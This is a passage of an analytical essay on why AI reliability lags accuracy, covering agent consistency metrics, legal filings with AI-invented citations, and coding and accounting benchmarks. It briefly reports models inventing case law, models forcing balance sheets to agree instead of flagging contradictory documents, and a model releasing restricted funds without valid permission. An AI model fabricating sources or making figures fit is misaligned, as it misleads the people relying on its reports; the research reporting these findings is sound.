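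Accuracy varies more than reliability among the 15 agents, partly because of how the scores work. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, a difference of 63 points, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, a difference of 0.18. The least accurate agent already had a robustness of 0.92, so a third of its reliability score had little room to rise. As a share of the distance from the lowest score to a perfect one, the range is 76% for accuracy and 58% for reliability, which is a much smaller contrast.

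Outcome consistency can also fall when an agent improves. An agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency on it. If a later version succeeds in three of five runs, the score drops to 0.04, although most customers would prefer the later version. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15, mainly because it fails so regularly. For a company that has to get a task right every time, pass^k is a better guide, because an agent that always fails scores 0 and only successes can raise the score.

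Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy, but they aren't entirely independent. An agent with average accuracy A can't have an outcome consistency below (2A − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. The Brier score also depends on accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated agent reports the same confidence on every task, it scores 0.75 when it succeeds half the time and 0.84 when it succeeds 80% of the time. In both cases, its confidence doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail.

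Another difficulty is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The researchers set it to zero to make runs as repeatable as possible. Users can't change the setting on reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, so these models ran with their usual randomness. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so this difference may have made them look less consistent than older ones.

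The task sets are also small. Each τ-bench task accounts for almost four percentage points, and GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. Each set was run with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and the results might differ with another.

These problems weaken the claim about the trend more than the findings about current agents. An agent that answers the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next causes problems for its users, whether or not earlier agents were less consistent.

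### Where the researchers might be wrong

In the post accompanying the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues gave three reasons they might be wrong. The first is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They made it before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence it, and the general trend held after the later corrections.

The second is that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. The researchers accept this in principle but doubt that agents based on language models are on track for the three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) that they think high-stakes autonomy needs. The most accurate agent in the study would have to fail 200 times less often to reach three nines, and 20,000 times less often to reach five.

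That comparison makes the target look further away than it is for many jobs, because researchers choose test tasks that current agents find hard. According to the final paper, accuracy will stay well short of perfect because new tests keep getting harder. This is true of tests, but routine work such as processing invoices doesn't get harder when a new model comes out. An agent could reach 99.9% reliability on one routine job while still scoring 80% on the latest test.

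The third reason is that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve fast. If the preprint's trend continued linearly, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. Rabanser and colleagues reject this extrapolation because, like Karpathy, they expect each additional nine of reliability to be about as hard to achieve as the last.

### Is inconsistency a lack of skill?

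An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five can evidently do the task, so it seems to lack something other than skill. But if skill is defined as the success rate, the agent's skill is 60%, and more training may raise it to 100%.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's research fellowship, offer a way to separate the two. They split a model's errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

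error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". Suppose a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent that always fails foreign invoices has an error of 0.1, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is zero. The agent that fails at random averages 0.9 on every invoice. Its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its incoherence is 90%.

Outcome consistency contains the same information, because the variance on a pass-or-fail task is (1 − consistency)/4. Applying this formula to Princeton's results gives an incoherence of 6% to 11% for the three least accurate agents and 15% to 25% for the six most accurate. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because a handful of runs won't capture all of the variation.

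Most of the error for each of these agents comes from failing the same tasks repeatedly, which looks like an ordinary lack of skill. As agents improve, inconsistency tends to make up a larger share of the remaining error. In an experiment with small models that Hägele and colleagues trained to imitate a mathematical procedure, larger models also reduced bias much faster than variance, learning the right objective sooner than they learned to achieve it consistently.

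In large language models, greater size made errors less incoherent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks it made no difference or made them more incoherent. The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors varied from one attempt to the next. This does not seem to be only because harder problems take longer, since incoherence also rose sharply when a model spent longer on a problem than it usually did.

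The models in that study, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, date from 2025, and the method works only where the right answer is clear, as with multiple-choice questions and programs that must pass tests. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts reduces incoherence, but they note that this is often impractical for an agent whose actions are irreversible. An agent issuing a refund, for example, could draft it five times and choose the most common amount, but it would have to do so before sending any money.

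Princeton's results show that agents with similar accuracy can differ in consistency. Two of the agents tested had accuracies of 50.3% and 52.8%, but outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.73. The first agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for at least 47% of tasks, while the second did so for at most 42%.

It is less clear whether developers need to work on consistency separately. Models may go through a period of mixed results on a task between always failing and always succeeding, in which case ordinary gains in skill will remove the inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues think consistency needs work of its own, and point out that it hardly improved while calibration and safety did. Testing several generations of models on the same tasks would help to settle this. If tasks with mixed results in one generation usually became reliable successes in the next, ordinary gains in skill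 would be enough. Inconsistency would be a separate problem if those results stayed mixed even as models learned to solve harder tasks.

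## Drafting, coding and financial operations compared

Drafting, coding and financial operations each include some tasks where an error does almost no harm and some where it does a great deal. People usually sort uses of AI by job, and assume that drafting can tolerate mistakes, finance can't, and coding is somewhere in between. That is a fair first guess, but it leaves out the variation within each job.

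### Drafting when somebody picks the best

Errors in brainstorming do little harm as long as the copywriter can see them, because she can throw away any slogan she doesn't like. Suppose, for illustration, that one slogan in twenty infringes the trademark of a rival she has never heard of. If she picks the best of ten, she avoids the dull ones, but her choice still has about a one-in-twenty chance of infringing. The chance may be higher, because a slogan that already sells another company's product is probably good, which makes her more likely to pick it.

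Text also stops being a draft once someone sends it. The same model may produce similar first drafts of an email to a colleague and a brief to a court, but a judge will rely on the brief, and the lawyer who signs it is responsible for all of its contents.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent decisions that look just like real ones. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. In April 2026, KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) put the total at more than 1,200. By 10 October it was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal-software company Vaquill (2026).

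Far more people now use AI to write court filings, so the rise doesn't prove that models invent cases more often than before. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. The database also misses invented cases that nobody noticed.

Most of the errors are serious. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 of them, of which 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations attributed to judges.

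The usual penalty is mild. Charlotin's database lists 50 decisions from 22 April to 6 May 2026. In 28 of them, the people at fault were representing themselves. Most of these people received only a warning, and the database records no fines for them. It records a payment for nine of the 18 lawyers, with a median of $2,500 and a maximum of $17,200. Payments can be much larger, and KIOS reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700.

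These amounts may help to explain why lawyers keep making the mistake. Suppose, again with hypothetical figures, that 1% of an AI system's citations are invented and a brief has 60 of them. The chance of at least one fake is about 45%. If courts always noticed and always fined the lawyer $2,500, the expected fine would be about $1,130, far more than the $300 it would cost to pay a clerk $5 per citation to confirm that each case exists. If courts noticed only one such brief in five, the expected fine would fall to about $226, less than the cost of checking. A lawyer who thinks only about fines could then decide not to check, although the client's case and the lawyer's own licence are also at stake.

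Williams separates errors present in a draft, such as an invented case, from omissions, such as a binding precedent the system overlooked. A diligent lawyer can look up every case in the brief, but can find a missing one only by redoing the research. Williams also notes that studies of legal AI measure how often it fails, but not how serious the failures are or how likely a reviewer is to catch them. The formula for when review is worthwhile requires all three numbers, so lawyers who want to check in proportion to the risk largely have to guess how much checking to do.

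### Who pays for a polished mistake

In a trademark dispute in New York, a lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put it through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed more false ones after the court challenged him. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the judge entered a default judgment against his client in February. In October she ordered the lawyer to personally pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the problem.

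That award, more than a hundred times the hypothetical $300 for checking 60 citations, gives a rough idea of what unchecked drafts can cost somebody else. In most of the cases above, nobody repays the opponent or the court. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Linda Kevins, a New York judge, warned in January that such mistakes waste the time and money of both.

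The same article describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven false or distorted quotations, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion.

Drafting with AI can lose an office more time than it saves, even when nobody is fined for the errors. Suppose an analyst uses AI to write a report in 20 minutes instead of two hours, and five colleagues then spend half an hour each working out why its figures don't match their sources. The analyst saves 100 minutes, but the colleagues spend 150, so the company loses 50 overall. Because other people do most of the work of dealing with errors, the analyst will accept a lower success rate than the company should. Fluent prose makes this worse, since readers used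 to be able to take clumsy writing as a sign that the thinking behind it might be careless too.

Professional rules are meant to make the person who decides whether to check a document bear the consequences of its errors. American lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of their filings however they produced them. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington School of Law, told KIOS that this means reading the cases. An employer could similarly make whoever sends a document responsible for its accuracy.

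### Code for one person and code for millions

Programmers apply two standards to coding. Karpathy said the march of nines applies to production software but not to casual "vibe coding", and his own use of AI shows a similar split. He told Patel that he uses the coding agents Claude and Codex daily and finds them extremely impressive, but that nobody can yet use an agent as they would an employee or an intern, because agents "just don't work".

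Agents have improved since October 2025, but the two opinions were compatible even then. A tool that a programmer watches can fail more often than an unsupervised employee and still be useful. Karpathy also blamed abilities that agents lacked, such as remembering what someone has told them, so the consequences of errors are only part of his explanation.

Suppose a script fails once in 1,000 runs. Someone who writes it, runs it ten times and deletes it has about a 1% chance of seeing it fail. If a company's website runs the same script a million times a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. The first user would consider the script finished and the company would not, even though the code is the same.

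Passing its tests doesn't show which standard the code meets. If a fault appears in one of every 1,000 situations that users create, a suite of 200 tests drawn at random from those situations would miss it 82% of the time. Maintainers also care about qualities that tests rarely measure, such as whether the next programmer will understand a change. If an AI-written fix works and saves its author two hours, but adds 20 minutes of work for each of the next ten people who edit it, the team loses 80 minutes overall.

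A prototype can become production software without any change to its code, as it does when the first customer enters a card number.

Spreadsheets are programs too, and *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial ones, similarly finds that a spreadsheet can calculate and still be wrong. The 12 Claude and GPT agents made mistakes in the final figures on fewer tasks than the eight Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen agents. Errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet accounted for 13% of the first group's faulty attempts and 47% of the second's. But the first group misread instructions and showed poor professional judgement about as often as the second, and these failures made up 85% of the first group's faulty attempts.

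One of the misreadings was to pay the full monthly salary twice a month. Every formula in such a spreadsheet could be flawless.

### AI in the accounts department

Accounting tasks vary as much as coding tasks. One of the simpler ones is classifying transactions, such as deciding whether a payment to a hotel belongs under travel or entertainment. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* bases the claim in its title on 2,000 transactions from four businesses, which both models and outsourced accountants classified. Digits sells accounting software and says its own product did best, so the claim needs independent confirmation, but it is plausible. ERP News reports that in tests by another company, DualEntry, models scored above 90% on classification and on journal entries, the individual records that make up the books.

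The month-end close is harder. Accountants have to find missing records, match the books against outside evidence and assign each cost to the right month before producing final balances. ERP News reports that accuracy dropped significantly on this kind of work. In Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, DualEntry co-founder Santiago Nestares explained the difficulty by saying that finance runs on "validated records" rather than drafts.

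A research team called Penrose used a year of records from a real software company to compare AI systems with a certified accountant. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that after the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. On a $3 million balance, a 1% error is an unexplained difference of $30,000, which carries over into the next month's starting balance. If a system added a new 1% error in the same direction every month, the balance would be about 12% off by the end of the year.

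Four larger tests cover accounting, finance and bank customer service. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gives nine models month-end tasks at ten invented companies, with deliberate traps in the files. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) asks six models to build a balance sheet from bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements. *Finch* (2026) uses finance and accounting workflows with 1,710 spreadsheets. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) has an agent run a bank's customer service, with the rules spread over about 700 documents. In one case, a simulated customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's policy requires the agent to cancel it.

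| Test | Number of tasks | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Month-end close | 160 | 56.4% of marking criteria met |
| Balance sheet from source documents | 480, plus 230 with contradictory documents | 46% of balance sheets exactly right |
| Spreadsheet workflows | 172 | 38.4% passed |
| Bank customer service | 97 | 25.5% right on a single attempt |

The systems in the table would miss even requirements far below the 99.8% needed for paying invoices. When Shi and colleagues gave the bank agents the relevant documents, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so difficulty finding the rules was not the main reason the agents failed.

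The tests probably understate how well AI would do on an average day in an accounts department. Benchek and colleagues chose companies whose tasks three leading models had done badly, and they didn't let the models ask clarifying questions, as a real accountant would. Many of the models in the other three tests date from 2025.

One of the worst-looking results is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the month-end test, no model got more than 2.6% of tasks completely right in all eight attempts. But another AI model marked the answers, and it rejected about 2.6% of the criteria that human experts thought an answer had met. A typical task has nearly 14 criteria, so if the marker's errors were independent, a perfect answer would pass about 70% of the time, and eight perfect answers would all pass only about 6% of the time. The low score therefore doesn't show how inconsistent the models were.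 A safer finding is that, for 58% of the tasks, no model produced a completely correct answer in any attempt. A system that could reliably produce perfect answers would almost certainly have had at least one of its eight marked correct.

### How fallible people keep dependable books

People make mistakes in accounts too. *AuditBench*, a test of AI on financial audits, notes that human auditors frequently miss errors even after extensive checks. When Benchek and colleagues tested their AI marker, they also measured how often experts disagree. Three experts independently judged whether answers met 1,687 criteria and agreed unanimously on 89.2%. On the rest, one expert differed from the other two, so each expert disagreed with the majority on an average of 3.6% of criteria. The AI marker disagreed with the majority on 2.9%.

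Some of those disagreements must have been matters of judgement, and marking answers differs from bookkeeping. Still, if experienced people are wrong even 1% of the time, a company that pays 10,000 invoices needs more than careful staff. Accountants have long relied on three controls.

Under double entry, a bookkeeper records every transaction in two places, for example as $500 less in the bank account and $500 more in office supplies. If the two sides of the books don't add up to the same total, somebody has made a mistake. Double entry can't catch a transaction that nobody recorded, or one with the same wrong amount on both sides.

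Reconciliation fills part of that gap by comparing the books with a record that somebody else keeps, such as a bank statement. A payment missing from the books shows up because the bank recorded it. Accountants have this advantage over lawyers, who can look up the cases a brief cites but have no independent list of the cases it should have cited.

The third control is second approval, in which one person prepares a payment and another authorises it. The approver can catch a payment that adds up correctly but goes to the wrong supplier. Second approval also makes theft harder, because a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice.

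Suppose a clerk gets 100 of 10,000 payments wrong. If the approver catches 80 of them, double entry reveals half of the remaining 20, and reconciliation reveals nine of the last ten, one error survives. The success rate has gone from 99% to 99.99% even though each check misses plenty. (These figures are invented, and reconciliation finds a wrong payment only after the money has gone, so the company still has to get it back.)

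### Whether the same controls work for AI

The arithmetic depends on each control catching errors that the others miss. If the three controls caught only 20%, 10% and 50% of an AI system's errors, 36 of the 100 would remain, and the success rate would be 99.64%.

Arithmetic checks seem to work well. Tumpati and colleagues used software to calculate the balance sheet implied by a model's journal entries, showed the model where its reported balance sheet differed, and let it try once more. This raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for three models. In 45 cases where one model's entries were right but its balance sheet was wrong, one round of feedback fixed 84.4%, while choosing the best of three attempts fixed 28.9%.

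Some of the document bundles contradicted themselves, and the right response was to report this instead of producing a balance sheet. After feedback, however, the rates at which two of the models identified the contradiction fell by 17 and 52 percentage points. The third model's rate fell by 13 points, which could be chance. Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushed the models to make the numbers agree when they should have questioned the documents. Human bookkeepers under pressure to balance the books can do the same, which is one reason companies want a second person to check the books.

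Books can also balance when entries cite the wrong supporting documents. One model made this error in 52% of the entries where it got the accounts and amounts right. Double-entry bookkeeping would accept all of these entries, but an auditor tracing them would find the wrong invoice.

The salary mistake from the spreadsheet test shows how an error might pass two controls. If a payroll agent actually paid everyone a full month's salary twice a month, the books would balance and match the bank statement, because the money did leave the account. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the payments with the employment contracts. If better AI makes fewer building errors but just as many misreadings, a growing share of its errors will be of this kind.

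That leaves more for the approver to catch, and a second copy of the same model is a poor approver because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. In the month-end test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a new lease as the total for the whole organisation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted the same kind of wrong cost figure from the same source.

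These are only two examples, and other results from the same test are more encouraging. Claude Fable 5 completely solved about 32 of the 160 tasks at least once. Muse Spark 1.1 never solved 16 of those, but it solved 18 others that Claude Fable 5 never did. Models that fail on such different tasks might catch some of each other's mistakes, although solving a task and spotting another model's error are different skills.

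Using more AI tools is not enough to catch invented citations. The New York lawyer's three rounds of AI review missed 14 invented cases. Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*, describes a man representing himself who consulted four AI platforms and still filed four invented citations. Looking up the citations in a database of real cases would have caught all of these, because a lookup doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

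The most promising arrangement for accounts follows the same idea. Ordinary software can check the totals and match payments against the bank's records cheaply and without repeating a language model's misunderstandings. People can then spend their time on questions that these checks can't settle, such as whether a document authorises a payment. Claude Fable 5 got one of these questions wrong when it treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted funds.

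### One output, three uses

Suppose an AI system classifies 92% of a company's transactions correctly. The table applies the threshold formula to three ways the company might use the results. All the figures are invented.

| What happens to the classification | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Required accuracy | Average value at 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bookkeeper sees it as a suggestion and confirms or changes it | $0.20 | $0.10 | 33% | +$0.18 |
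| It goes straight into the books, and someone corrects errors at the month-end | $0.50 | $5 | 91% | +$0.06 |
| It goes into a tax return, and the tax office finds the error | $0.50 | $200 | 99.75% | −$15.54 |

The task, the system and the skill are the same in every row, yet a manager who asks whether AI can "do accounting" could truthfully be told yes, barely or no. The company earns the most from the first use, even though each right answer is worth less there, because the bookkeeper keeps the cost of wrong answers so low.

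A task's name still helps predict how its output will usually be used, since most slogans are discarded and most invoices are paid. It also gives some indication of difficulty, and the month-end tests suggest that closing the books is hard for AI however the result is used. But when the name and the use suggest different tolerances for error, the use is the better guide. A first attempt at a reconciliation that meets 56% of the criteria might save an accountant some time if she treats it as a rough draft, while a brief with 59 real cases and one invented one can bring its author before a disciplinary board.

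## Does uneven usefulness come from error costs or from uneven skill?

An AI system can fall short of what a job requires because mistakes there have serious consequences or because the system is bad at the work. The consequences of mistakes and the system's skill both vary from job to job. One way to compare their effects is to hold each constant in turn and count the jobs the system would still fail.

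### Six tasks

The table does this for six tasks, with invented figures. A task is worth automating if the success rate is at least the required accuracy.

| Task | Success rate | Required accuracy | Worth automating? | If every task required 70% | If every success rate were 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting slogans | 95% | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting a memo | 95% | 70% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
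| Issuing refunds | 95% | 99.8% | No | Yes | No |
| Paying invoices | 97% | 99.9% | No | Yes | No |
| Reading a clock | 50% | 70% | No | No | Yes |
| Writing a textbook proof | 98% | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The system is worth using for three of the six tasks. If every task required 70% accuracy, it would also be good enough for refunds and invoices, and would fail only at reading clocks. If it got 95% of every task right, it would be good enough at reading clocks but would still fail at refunds and invoices. So two of the three failures come from high error costs and one comes from low skill.

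This result fits the moderate version of the threshold argument better than the strong one. The strong version implies that hardly any failures should remain once every task requires the same accuracy, and the clock is a counterexample to that.

Some failures would remain after either change. Suppose the system reads 60% of one kind of medical scan correctly and a hospital needs 99%. Lowering the requirement to 70% isn't enough, and neither is raising the success rate to 95%. Researchers who studied how AI models misread clocks warned that similar failures could have more severe consequences in medical imaging or driving (IEEE Spectrum, 2025). When skill is low and errors are very harmful, there is no good way to say how much each contributes to the failure.

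### Why the split depends on what one counts

The two-to-one split between failures caused by error costs and failures caused by lack of skill depends on which tasks are in the table. If it included two more tasks like the clock, such as counting where lines cross and reading a pressure gauge, lack of skill would account for three failures out of five. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks people might give to AI. Even with a complete list, a researcher would have to decide whether tasks that take up more working hours should count for more.

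The unit matters even more. The next table shows how far the system falls short on the three tasks it fails.

| Task | Shortfall in percentage points | Shortfall in nines |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing refunds | 4.8 | 1.40 |
| Paying invoices | 2.9 | 1.48 |
| Reading a clock | 20 | 0.22 |
| The clock's share of the total | 72% | 7% |

Most of the shortfall comes from low skill when measured in percentage points, but almost all of it comes from high error costs when measured in nines, which depend on the proportion of errors eliminated. The system has to eliminate two of every five errors to reach 70% on clocks, and 24 of every 25 to reach 99.8% on refunds.

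Both units are legitimate, though nines are a better guide to how long the wait will be if Karpathy is right about the work each nine takes. Anyone who claims that error costs explain "most" of AI's unevenness should say which unit they mean.

The levels chosen for the comparison, 70% and 95%, also affect the result. If every task required 96%, the system would be reliable enough for invoices and proofs but not for slogans, memos, refunds or clocks, and differences in skill would appear to explain all of the unevenness. For these reasons, no single percentage can describe how much of the unevenness comes from error costs. Evidence can still show whether each cause has a substantial effect.

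### Tests that count every error the same

A wrong answer on an ordinary test earns no marks, however serious or minor the mistake would be in real life. Uneven test scores therefore can't be due to uneven error costs.

One of the plainest examples of uneven skill is ClockBench, which tests how well people and AI models read analogue clocks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the best model's accuracy as 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. Google's Gemini Deep Think had already scored high enough for a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

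The gap between models and people at reading clocks used to be wider. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes the first results, in which 11 models and five people answered 720 questions about 180 clocks. The best model got 13.3% right and the people got 89.1%. On a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the top score was 39.4%, from the "Instruct" version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL. The "Thinking" version of the same model, which reasons at length before answering, scored 14.4%. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help a model that has misread the picture.

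ClockBench can't show how common such gaps are, because its creator, Alek Safar, designed it to be easy for people and hard for AI. Any model will look uneven on a collection of tests chosen that way.

Tests also differ in difficulty, so a model could score 90% on one and 50% on another simply because the second is harder for everyone. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, deal with this by comparing the model with people on each task:

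z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores.

A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. The researchers limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one superhuman result can't dominate. The list of z values is the model's "jaggedness profile", and their standard deviation is its "jaggedness index". A model that is equally far ahead of people on every task, or equally far behind, has an index of zero.

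Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests: AIME, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both mathematics and puzzles, and its performance is more even because it improved more where it had been weak. Two tests are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration. The human mathematics scores also come from experts, while the puzzle scores do not. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would be further ahead in mathematics and probably more uneven.

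The index doesn't account for how serious a mistake is, so it measures only unevenness of skill. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing it with "perceived jaggedness", the unevenness that users experience. They think the two might differ because users write poor prompts, or because tests don't resemble real tasks. The seriousness of errors could be another reason. An accountant who needs 99.8% accuracy may see a serious weakness where a test shows a respectable 95%.

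Gaps in skill can close quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The best AI score when the test was released in March 2026 was 0.50%, according to the foundation. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the information in the model's context.

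The score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, but if it is treated as a success rate, that is a gain of less than half a nine. The systems in the refund and invoice examples each need about three times that gain. If each nine takes a long time to gain, weaknesses at tasks like these games may disappear long before AI can be trusted with refunds. Error costs would then explain a growing share of the remaining unevenness.

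### One model, different standards

Judging the same model's work by different standards avoids the problem of uneven skill, since the model and its mistakes stay the same. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 test of Android programming, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 28.0% of 30 tasks, but its attempts were 82.2% complete on average. If a solved task counts as 100% complete, the failed attempts averaged about 75%.

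A programmer who plans to finish the work herself may find this model very capable, while a company that wants to release the code without reviewing it would find it unusable. The 82.2% could overstate how much work the model saves the programmer, because the missing quarter of a failed task could take longer than the rest. With only 30 tasks, the true share of solved tasks could be anywhere from about 13% to 42%.

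METR's time horizons show the same effect, since a model's horizon is much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%.

Whether a model's best or worst results matter more also depends on the use. Coey says the worst results matter in chatbot safety, because even one conversation that contributes to a user's psychosis can have terrible consequences. Both matter in driving, because a car can prevent accidents by sensing more than a person can and by avoiding mistakes that no person would make. Coey also warns against treating the worst results as a cautious measure of progress. If a model's skills are very uneven, its average performance will be far beyond human level by the time its weakest skill reaches that level, so people who watch only the weakest skill will notice the progress late.

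Uneven skill doesn't always make a system less useful. In a simple model Coey describes, a job succeeds only if every task in it succeeds, and an employer can pay to separate the tasks. Suppose a job has two tasks. An AI system gets the first right 99% of the time and the second 60% of the time, while a person gets the first right 90% of the time and the second 95% of the time.

| Who does the job | Chance that both tasks succeed |
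|---|---|
| The AI system | 59% |
| The person | 86% |
| The AI system does the first task, the person the second | 94% |

An AI system's weakness at one task hardly matters if the employer can easily separate that task from the rest of the job, but it rules the system out of the whole job if the tasks are too closely linked to separate. Coey expects employers to reorganise jobs to make them easier to split, since existing jobs took shape before AI.

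Adding a check can also change what the same model is good for, as arithmetic feedback did in the balance-sheet test by Tumpati and colleagues and doctors' reviews did in Utah's prescription pilot. These cases show that checks improve results and win permission to use a model, but not how much more people use it as a result. A company could measure that by giving the check to a randomly chosen half of its offices and comparing how much work each half hands over to the model.

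Anthropic has some evidence that use can change without a new model. From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work by its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, although better skill alone should have produced a jump with each new model. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more independence than people give them. The growth could reflect users' increasing trust, more ambitious projects or improvements to the product. It therefore shows that skill isn't the only influence on use, but it doesn't isolate the effect of error costs.

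### Are the last nines just skill?

One objection is that the contrast between skill and error costs is partly false. Suppose one invoice in 20 is unusual, and a system gets 99.9% of the ordinary ones right but only 2% of the unusual ones. Its overall success rate is 95%. An accountant who says the system isn't reliable enough for the job and an engineer who says it can't read unusual invoices would be describing the same failures.

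As the objection says, a developer can make the system reliable enough only by improving its skill, at least if the workflow stays the same. But the system may have just as many blind spots when it writes slogans, where nobody minds them. It fails on unusual invoices because it lacks skill, and those failures stop the accounts department from using it because wrong payments are costly, so removing either cause would solve the problem.

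Rare inputs don't account for every failure either. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes tests in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and the added detail is that five of them are rather small. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse when such details were added. Ordinary questions often contain irrelevant details, so this weakness would show up in everyday use too. Princeton's repeated runs also showed that agents sometimes fail at a task they complete on another attempt.

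### Can costly errors cause low skill?

Another objection is that AI can't learn by trial and error on tasks where mistakes do serious harm. A company can let a system write thousands of bad slogans and learn from the results, but it can't let the system send thousands of payments to the wrong suppliers. The system may become better at slogans because bad ones do little harm. In the six-task table, a gap that arose this way would count as a lack of skill, even though the difference in harm had caused it.

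This would make error costs more important than they appear in the table. It is plausible for driving, where a company can't cause crashes on purpose to collect data. Reading clocks is a clear exception. A developer can test a model on a million pictures of clocks without harming anyone, yet models were still bad at reading them, so low skill can evidently have other causes.

Developers can also have AI systems practice where mistakes are harmless, such as on last year's invoices or a simulated road. How well this works depends on how closely the practice resembles the real job. According to Stanford HAI, robots in one software simulation now succeed at 89.4% of manipulation tasks, while robots in real households succeed at only 12% of their tasks. The two tests use different tasks, so the gap doesn't only reflect what is lost outside the simulation, but it is large enough to suggest that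 harmless practice only partly replaces practice on the real job.

Researchers could test how much the consequences of errors hold back skill by comparing pairs of tasks that need similar abilities but differ in how safely a system can practise them. If skill grew equally fast in both tasks, the objection that these consequences hold back skill would be much weaker.

### Are drafting and driving comparable?

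The usual contrast between drafting emails and driving compares two different systems. A chatbot writes the email, while a self-driving car runs specialised software with cameras and other sensors, and has to react in a fraction of a second. The success of chatbots and the slow arrival of self-driving cars therefore can't show that a single system is equally skilled at both tasks but faces different standards.

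This is a good objection to using driving as the main example. It also counts against the strong version of the argument. That version depends on "AI" having a general level of ability that would be visible everywhere if errors were equally serious, and a chatbot and a driverless car don't share one.

Each system has to meet the requirements of its own job, so the threshold doesn't depend on the comparison. A single system with several uses gives better evidence for the role of error costs. For example, the accounting software's classifications can serve as suggestions, as entries in the books or as figures in a tax return. Within driving, the best comparison would be between two services with identical software, one with an attentive human supervisor and one without.

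### What workers actually use AI for

If the consequences of errors shape the use of AI, workers should use it less than its abilities suggest in tasks where mistakes are serious. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best data on this in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* In four surveys of American workers between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those AI regularly helped with.

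They compared the answers with "exposure" scores, earlier researchers' estimates of where a language model could at least double a worker's productivity. Exposure is a rough stand-in for skill. The score with the highest assumed AI capability explained 44% of the variation in use between tasks. The table shows some of the tasks where its predictions were worst.

| Task | Predicted share of workers using AI | Actual share |
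|---|---|---|
| Prescribing medical treatments or devices | 25.5% | 4.9% |
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 27.6% | 7.9% |
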